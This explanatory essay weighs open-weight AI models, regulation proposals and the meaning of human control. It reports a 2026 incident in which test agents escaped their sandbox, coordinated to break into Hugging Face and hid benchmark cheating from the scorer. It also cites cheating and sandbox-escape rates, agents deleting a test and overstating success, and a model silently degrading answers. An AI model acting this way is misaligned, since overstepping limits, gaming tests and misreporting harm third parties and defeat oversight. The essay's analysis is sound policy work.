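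I think the best reply is to give up the general claim and defend a narrower one about computer security. A software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it and send the fix to millions of machines within days, which no vaccine maker can do. Attackers also already have capable open-weight models, so keeping similar models from defenders won't stop attackers from using them. Interconnects published a version of this reply in April, before the letter appeared. Lambert asked people to keep their fears about open models "very specific" and to consider monitoring or regulating particular abilities instead of openness as a whole. Under that approach, a developer could publish a model that is good at programming but wasn't trained on the most dangerous biological material.

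The narrower claim also has gaps. Hugging Face points out that much of the software built into older devices is closed and no longer maintained. If a model finds a flaw in an old hospital pump, there may be no patch for it, which would put the hospital in a position closer to the vaccine maker's. Lambert himself conceded that cyberattacks might be a "red line" beyond which publishing a model becomes morally doubtful.

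### The argument from concentrated power

Someone could reject the argument about defenders and still support wide access, on the grounds that strong unrestricted models, if they exist, shouldn't belong only to governments and large companies. Such models already exist, since a developer can always switch off the limits on its own model.

Delangue made this case in 2023, long before the July attack, when he told TIME that the biggest risk was power and understanding being "concentrated in the hands of a few". Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

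Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a recent example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's belief that the decision "was theirs to make". The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), complained that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own research. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants AI research to slow down should make sure it can't use the model for that research either.

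Wide access matters more under an authoritarian government. Such a government can block a website or press a company to close an account, but neither step cuts off an open-weight model that is already on a dissident's laptop. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* describes these models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is surely too strong, since activists managed without them for a long time.

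The belief that no small group should hold this much power is a value that no experiment could refute, but whether open weights spread power is an empirical question. They seem to do so only in part. Lambert guessed in April that running an open-weight model on the scale of Anthropic's Claude Mythos might take about a hundred high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day. He meant this to reassure people that such a model wouldn't arm every teenager, but the same cost would shut out most activists and small charities. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei made a similar point in August, writing that open weights help a little but mainly shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. Smaller models do run on ordinary computers, so open weights spread some power, though not the power of the strongest systems.

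Konwinski largely accepts this. He takes the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a shared research centre with public and charitable funding and a great deal of computing power, where scientists could work on advanced models without joining a private company. He concedes that the centre's budget still wouldn't match those of the largest companies.

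In August, Sacks put the disagreement more starkly, writing that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn considers this a false choice, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they all must follow safety rules. Amodei likewise argues that courts and other institutions can limit a company's power without everyone having its models' weights. His argument is reasonable for countries with independent courts, but it does little for dissidents elsewhere.

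## The case for rules that bind every capable model, and the case for waiting

Some people want capable AI models treated like the restaurants in Kahn's comparison, so that anyone may publish or sell one that meets a common standard. Others would not restrict open-weight models until one contributes to a serious attack. Hardly anyone on either side expects every developer and user to keep safety limits voluntarily, but they disagree about whether governments should act before or after the first serious harm.

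### Amodei's three measures

Dario Amodei set out his version of common rules in a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and described two dangers that worried him more than Chinese competition.

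Amodei thinks the greater danger is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this danger. The worst case may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. The lesser danger, which he thinks open weights can make worse, is that people use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model behaves in ways nobody intended.

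The ban on Chinese models that he rejects would help with neither, since it would stop an insurer in Ohio from sorting claims with Kimi K3 while a ransomware gang carried on using it. He proposes three other measures:

1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop the smuggling. More computing power generally produces more capable models, and China can't make enough chips of its own.
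2. Act against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American leaders despite the chip controls.
3. Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

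Only the tests deal directly with misuse. In June, Amodei had proposed that they cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In an essay that month, he wrote that he had previously supported milder steps, such as transparency laws, because nothing stronger seemed possible. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that turned out to be very good at hacking, convinced him that those steps weren't enough.

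The July post leaves it to the tests to show whether open weights are riskier. A developer that found a way to make its weights resist misuse could then publish a model that would otherwise fail. But a sensible tester would have to assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's refusals, so under the same rule such a model would probably be less likely to pass than a hosted one with the same abilities.

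Amodei concedes that the tests would work only if the Chinese government agreed to them. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would kill people in China too. This argument is less persuasive for cyberattacks, since a government may welcome security holes in its rivals' computers. In the same post, he also asks Washington to deny China chips and deter Chinese developers from distillation, which doesn't help secure China's agreement.

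Other supporters of common rules dispute that giving everyone the same model would make people safe. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that safety should be based on a balance of power. David Wroe, a security analyst, replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that strategists found it hard enough to keep a nuclear balance stable between two countries, and that AI would have 8.3 billion players. He also points out that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats.

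The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that even equal access to models wouldn't be enough, because defenders need a better model first to finish their repairs in time, and open weights can offer equal access at most.

### Releasing models in tiers

Common rules could also allow options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe.

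Özcan and colleagues give an example of what happens without a shared standard. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

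Under their scheme, most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but would clearly help science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Alternatively, researchers could experiment on the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. If no arrangement were safe enough, the developer wouldn't release the model. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

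Downloads for vetted researchers are the weakest part of this plan. One careless or dishonest laboratory could put the weights on the internet, making them permanently available to everyone. A sandbox is safer because the provider keeps the weights, but it is effectively a hosted model with unusually good access for researchers. The scheme therefore shifts from downloads to hosting as models become more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

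The tiers also don't stop developers from ignoring them, so they need much the same international agreement as Amodei's tests. Özcan and colleagues still think governments should start now. They say that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that beats people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10^25 or more calculations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence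 was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and "the corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare these punishments to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

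The bill's sponsors worry more about AI that nobody controls than about criminals with downloaded models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay work if their models outpaced their safeguards, but have done nothing meaningful to keep those promises. It also criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken their restrictions.

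The bill could nevertheless affect people who download models. It would ban anyone from developing, funding, deploying or possessing a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The ban on possession could apply to a student who has the weights on a laptop, whereas Amodei's tests would apply only to the developer. One of the traits is the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, according to the sponsors' press release, today's models can already do this, so the bill would outlaw products people now use.

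Even some people who want strong regulation oppose the bill. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he is open to a temporary pause. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. If the United States acts alone, people elsewhere can still publish and download Chinese models. The bill makes international agreements a goal of American policy, but it can't make other governments sign them. In November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" covering only AI that builds better AI.

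### Whether common rules protect the largest companies

Rules that bind every capable model may favor the companies that can most easily afford to comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics such as David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

The technology blog Techdirt (2026) makes the charge in more detail. It accepts that Amodei's tests would apply to Claude too, but warns that compulsory testing can turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can manage. It is harsher about distillation, arguing that if tests can find a dangerous ability however a model acquired it, acting against distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper rivals. Anthropic certainly has an interest here. The White House has accused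 Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Next Web observed that no other company in the argument could point to such a direct commercial injury, but added that this doesn't make the safety case wrong.

Amodei denies wanting protection from competition, and he opposes the ban on Chinese models that would have provided it. His exemption for weaker models also answers part of the complaint about cost, since a university that publishes a small model wouldn't need a compliance department. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford a test, but a startup that reaches the same ability cheaply might find it much harder. In July, American officials had no detailed safety standards from which anyone could estimate the cost.

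Amodei's defence of stopping distillation is only partly convincing. He wants to stop it mainly because it helps an authoritarian state catch up, so Techdirt is judging the measure by a purpose other than its main one. But someone who doesn't share his fears about China has little reason to support the measure, and it obviously benefits Anthropic.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Liability spares small developers a test before every release. But it works best against companies that can be found and can pay damages, and victims can usually sue only after they have been harmed.

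### Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about superintelligent AI but thinks his allies shouldn't campaign against open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he predicts that open weights probably won't last for highly capable models, and he would let this become clear in the normal course of events.

He considers takeover by AI separately from misuse by people. He says closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years. If the large companies learn to make their own models safe, those models can use the six months to warn people and prepare defences before an equally capable open-weight model appears. If the companies don't learn this, their own models are dangerous anyway, and open weights are not the cause of the disaster.

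Alexander's argument about misuse is mostly political. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Campaigning early is therefore slow and unpopular, and worthwhile only if waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. It would be too late with a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

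Criminal hacking doesn't pass this test. If open-weight models cause billions of dollars of damage, Alexander expects governments to panic and ban them long before the internet collapses. He finds biological attacks more frightening but expects a similar pattern. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first sign might be a campaign of anthrax letters that kills two people instead of one, after which governments would ban everything.

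Alexander admits that accepting such deaths sounds callous. But he thinks the supporters of open weights would win a fight now, and that his side should save its influence for dangers that give no warning. He also values open weights because they are the only way for a person to own an AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

The six months of warning matter only if someone notices the danger in a closed model, tells a government and persuades it to act before the open-weight version arrives, but Amodei complained in June that legislation moves very slowly. Chip controls and action against distillation, which Amodei supports, could lengthen the warning period and might make waiting safer. Alexander could accept these measures, because he doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to harm open weights.

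His plan also depends on which governments panic. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban after an American attack wouldn't necessarily stop the next release. A ban also wouldn't remove the copies people already had. It could at most prevent the publication of stronger models, so his plan works only if the first attack comes while the published models are still fairly weak.

### Whether a small attack would come first

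Alexander himself raises what he considers the best objection. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between when AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness and when it multiplies it a thousandfold, in which case the first AI-assisted attack might be a catastrophe.

If attempts happen at random, *λ* of them a year on average, and the gap between the two levels lasts *T* years, the chance of no attempt during the gap is e^(−*λT*). With one attempt every two years and a gap of one year, that chance is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will also make attacks more frequent. If it doubled the number of attempts, the chance would fall to about 37%, and if the gap also lasted two years, to about 14%. Nobody knows the real values, but the warning is far from certain if the gap is short.

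An attempt also has to attract attention. If the typical attack kills nobody, which Alexander offers as reassurance, it may not frighten a government into acting, and that weakens his argument. Investigators may not even learn that AI helped, because a downloaded model leaves no record with a provider. If half of the attempts went unnoticed in this way, the 37% in the example would go back up to 61%.

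His other reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. This is stronger, since criminals hack people all the time and the damage would almost certainly come before a biological catastrophe. But a government alarmed by hacking might spend more on computer security and do nothing about biological risks. People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Clément Delangue and Sacks used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for fewer restrictions on the models available to defenders, while Sanders and Casar cited OpenAI's loss of control over its agents as a reason for a ban.

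### Deaths from misuse against the risk of takeover

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a mid-2025 post on the forum GreaterWrong, reaches a conclusion close to Alexander's but expects far more deaths. It estimates that publishing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The average is high because of a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people, though most years would have no such disaster.

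The post puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the larger figure requires a chance of about 0.3%, or allowing for deadlier pandemics and other attacks. The estimate also makes Alexander's first foreshock seem a less useful guide, because a few small attacks would reveal little about the worst one. Heavy publicity for an early attack might even inspire more attacks, as seems to happen with mass shootings.

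At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The post says the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are probably not that large. It still argues that release would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the bigger danger of losing control of later AI systems. Researchers outside the AI companies could retrain the models and study their inner workings, which might help them learn how to control those later systems. More people would also see what AI can do and take the risks seriously.

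This conclusion depends heavily on how likely a takeover is. The post puts the chance at about 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.7 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive. At that level, a year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the expected total by more than one part in 17,000. If the expected toll were only 0.1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be more than 1%, which would be hard to achieve with some extra research and publicity.

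Nobody could measure an effect as small as one part in 17,000, and an equally small effect in the other direction would reverse the result. According to the post itself, open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable as well as safer. One commenter found that safety researchers mostly worked with small models, with little sign that they had used DeepSeek's largest ones. If that remains true, developers could withhold their most capable models and still preserve most of the research benefit by publishing small ones. Another commenter suggested that North Korea might not be able to build a leading model but could retrain one for dangerous purposes.

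Given these doubts, the post doesn't campaign for release, which it describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. It also asks people who worry about takeover not to campaign against release. It recommends that developers test their models, filter out dangerous virology data and support better screening of DNA orders. It says release would benefit research much less if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

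The post also argues that open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. Closed models may already have passed the first threshold. Reason reports that in November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That isn't quite the same measure, but if open-weight models are only months behind, the post's argument for tolerating them may not hold for much longer.

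## Whether acting on human input amounts to human control

Whether people control an AI system that acts only on their input depends on what they mean by control. The word can mean at least four things:

- a person starts the system;
- a person can foresee what it will do;
- a person can stop it;
- society can hold someone to account for the result.

Suppose a florist tells an agent to collect her unpaid bills and goes to lunch, and the agent sends a letter threatening a bride's mother with court. The florist started the agent, but she probably expected a few polite reminders and didn't foresee the threat. She could have stopped the letter if she had been watching, but she can't take it back now. Whether anyone is held responsible depends on things outside the agent, such as whether the software kept a record and whether the law blames the florist or the company that sold it.

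If an AI system acts only on human input, a person has to start it, but that does not ensure that anyone controls what it does next. A skier who sets off an avalanche, for example, cannot steer or stop it. When an agent works unattended, people need other ways to foresee what it will do, stop it and hold someone accountable, such as testing, monitoring and law.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

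All four kinds of control came into question in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

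METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions were clear. Each agent was told to use only the named weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible, though the test's developers hadn't intended this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

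As usual for such tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. The test also ran without three other protections the company uses elsewhere: standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions, and software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet.

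The sandbox let agents fetch software packages through an internal service, which they also used to leave messages for one another and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

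According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

OpenAI took a long time to find out what had happened:

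| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advise that it needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
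| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore took 12 days from the agents' return to the internet, and nine from the start of the break-in, to work out that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents had gone from a single server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

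### Whether people or the system did it

On one reading, people caused the incident by setting the goal and removing the limits. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, compares the incident to an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against a program it couldn't beat. The model hacked the game in 88% of its runs. "Nothing malfunctioned," Ward writes, and a person could have switched off every barrier meant to prevent such behaviour.

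OpenAI's own findings support much of this. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded models for cheating, for example when an agent broke into the place where a reference answer was stored and copied the answer. Such tampering became more common as training went on. OpenAI also chose to run the test without its usual monitoring, and its staff let the test continue after the June alert.

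The other reading is that the system did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The attack went against the instructions, and many agents noted this in their reasoning. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and took that as permission. A few agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

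The "GO" message is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI acts only on human input. A person launched every run, but much of what the agents did next was in response to other agents. METR examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. The human input was a set of security exercises, and software wrote the messages that directed hundreds of agents against Hugging Face.

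The agents don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that every destructive command to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation. Forlini also suggests that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating. METR's report, published a month later, makes that hard to believe of most of them, because they discussed at length how to hide their cheating from the scorer.

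The two readings are compatible. OpenAI's staff had control in the sense that they started the system and made the choices that allowed it to go wrong. But they didn't foresee the attack, even though OpenAI had studied cheating by models for a decade and had seen warning signs for weeks.

They could also stop the agents, but this was of little use until they knew about the attack. The attack had mostly died down on 12 July because a large group of agents stopped running at once, and METR couldn't find out why. Even after the discovery, OpenAI did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and it found one more version running on 29 July.

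OpenAI published a detailed account and gave METR about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. It also chose the dates that METR could examine. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. But it also admits that some of its editorial decisions took account of the risk that companies might stop inviting investigators in. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents.

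The records were so long that METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. This is another problem that a crash investigator doesn't have. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### How often agents do what nobody asked

The July incident shows that agents can go far beyond their instructions, but not how often they do. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal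 in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

Of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the human input can't explain the difference. A manager who gives two models the same job may find that only one does it honestly.

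Stricter instructions reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis describes giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the instructions, and auditing all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and stated that cheating meant automatic failure. Four of the models, however, cheated more when warned.

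Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour without prompting any model to cheat. On its cybersecurity tests, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in July. AISI treats these figures as minimums because the software it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. When asked, the models didn't always admit to cheating.

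Newer models may be better at staying within bounds. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The lower rate may mean that the model is more careful, or just that it is better at recognising tests.

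These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave in ordinary work, because test designers choose situations that tempt a model to cheat, and most working days contain fewer of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

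The rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. A score from one set-up may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another.

A low rate of cheating can still produce many incidents if enough agents are running. At 0.8%, about 80 of 10,000 runs would include cheating. Most of these might be trivial, but in July one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others, and a test that runs each agent alone can't measure that kind of spread.

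It is harder still to say whether small cheats predict serious ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that they do. InternetUA mentions supporting research by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That would make cheating a useful warning sign, but nobody can yet convert a cheating rate into the probability of another break-in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. These cases show that the problem is real, but we can't work out a rate without knowing how many other runs went smoothly.

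### Open-weight models and careless operators

Most research on keeping AI under control assumes that whoever runs the model wants to control it and will take at least basic precautions. OpenAI's precautions included a sandbox, security alerts and staff to respond to them, and it could lock away the research model's weights once it understood the problem. These measures were inadequate in July, but they eventually ended the episode.

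Someone who runs a downloaded model may have none of these things. Suppose a hobbyist puts an open-weight model on a rented server, tells it to make money online and gives it a bank account. He removes its refusals because they keep interrupting the work, and after a week he stops checking on it. He started the agent, so it is still acting on human input. But he doesn't know what it is doing, no provider is watching, and if he kept no records, an investigator may never learn which model was involved. If the agent copied itself to other machines, switching off his server wouldn't stop it, and the model's developer couldn't stop it either.

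The hobbyist is careless, but other operators may want an agent that nobody can stop. A criminal gang, for example, might see an off switch as something the police could use. Safety techniques can't help much if the operator doesn't want to use them.

The danger from open-weight models may be smaller than this suggests. The lead that Scott Alexander relies on gives companies with closed models some time to study new kinds of misbehaviour and prepare defences. Also, few hobbyists could afford to launch tens of thousands of agents at once and run some of them for days, as OpenAI did. The July attack depended on that scale, because the agents shared discoveries that would have been difficult or impossible for one agent to make alone.

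These reasons are stronger for individuals than for governments or well-funded gangs, and they may not last. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in the July incident. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the worst results for cheating in Gray Swan's tests. Closed weights don't guarantee good behaviour either, since two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reportedly did worse still.

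The July incident involved closed models, but if a company with a security team took 12 days to notice what its agents were doing, an operator with no security team might never notice.

### Microsoft's draft code

A developer can also try to build respect for human control into the model. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

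This is close to what went wrong in July, when agents with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to pass. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent in that position should report that it can't do the task and stop. OpenAI has since said it is training its models to do much the same. A model that gives up easily is less useful, though, and customers may prefer one that finds a way. An agent that can't open a locked spreadsheet should probably ask for the password, even if it could guess it.

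Writing the rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Kouremetis found that models cheated despite explicit warnings. When Microsoft published the draft code, it hadn't yet used it in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide its work from 2027. Even if Microsoft's models followed the code perfectly, the code binds only Microsoft. Another developer can still train its models to finish the task at any cost, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it.

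## Who leaves limits out, and whether limits last

One premise of the argument about AI as a tool is that some people will leave safety limits out, and some already do. Some companies publish capable models without reporting any safety tests, and some hobbyists remove the refusals from a more careful company's model. If hobbyists can always do that, the company's care may not matter much. Nobody has yet built limits that a determined person can't remove from a downloaded model, but some methods make removal much harder.

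### What developers report about their own models

The largest developers of closed models have written policies on when a model needs extra protection. In most of these, the company promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two examples. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests gave an early warning about chemical and biological risks.

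In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep these promises under pressure. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

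Developers of open-weight models report much less. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released new models in 2025. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model of that year, looking for safeguards that could still have an effect after someone downloads the model.

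| Safeguard | Developers that reported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe material from the training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing a copy that somebody has tampered with | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to identify or trace copies | 0 |

The six were Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai and GSAI-ML, which makes the model Llada, reported none of the five safeguards.

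These figures reflect what developers reported, which may differ from what they did. A company may filter its data without reporting it. But Casper and colleagues counted even a single sentence as a report, and some of the six described later stages of training rather than the removal of dangerous material from the start. The survey left out the separate filters that several companies publish with their models, because users can choose not to install them.

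OpenAI was the only developer to report testing a tampered copy. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained them as an attacker might and tested them. According to Zhang, the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical know-how in biology, and rival open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks, and went ahead with it. Reporting such tests at least lets outsiders see what the developer knew, though testing a model doesn't commit the developer to holding it back.

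A developer can have a safety policy and still not publish assessments of its models. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own framework, which doesn't promise that assessments will be made public. Mistral, a French developer, had published a framework for screening users' inputs but no further tests of what its models could do.

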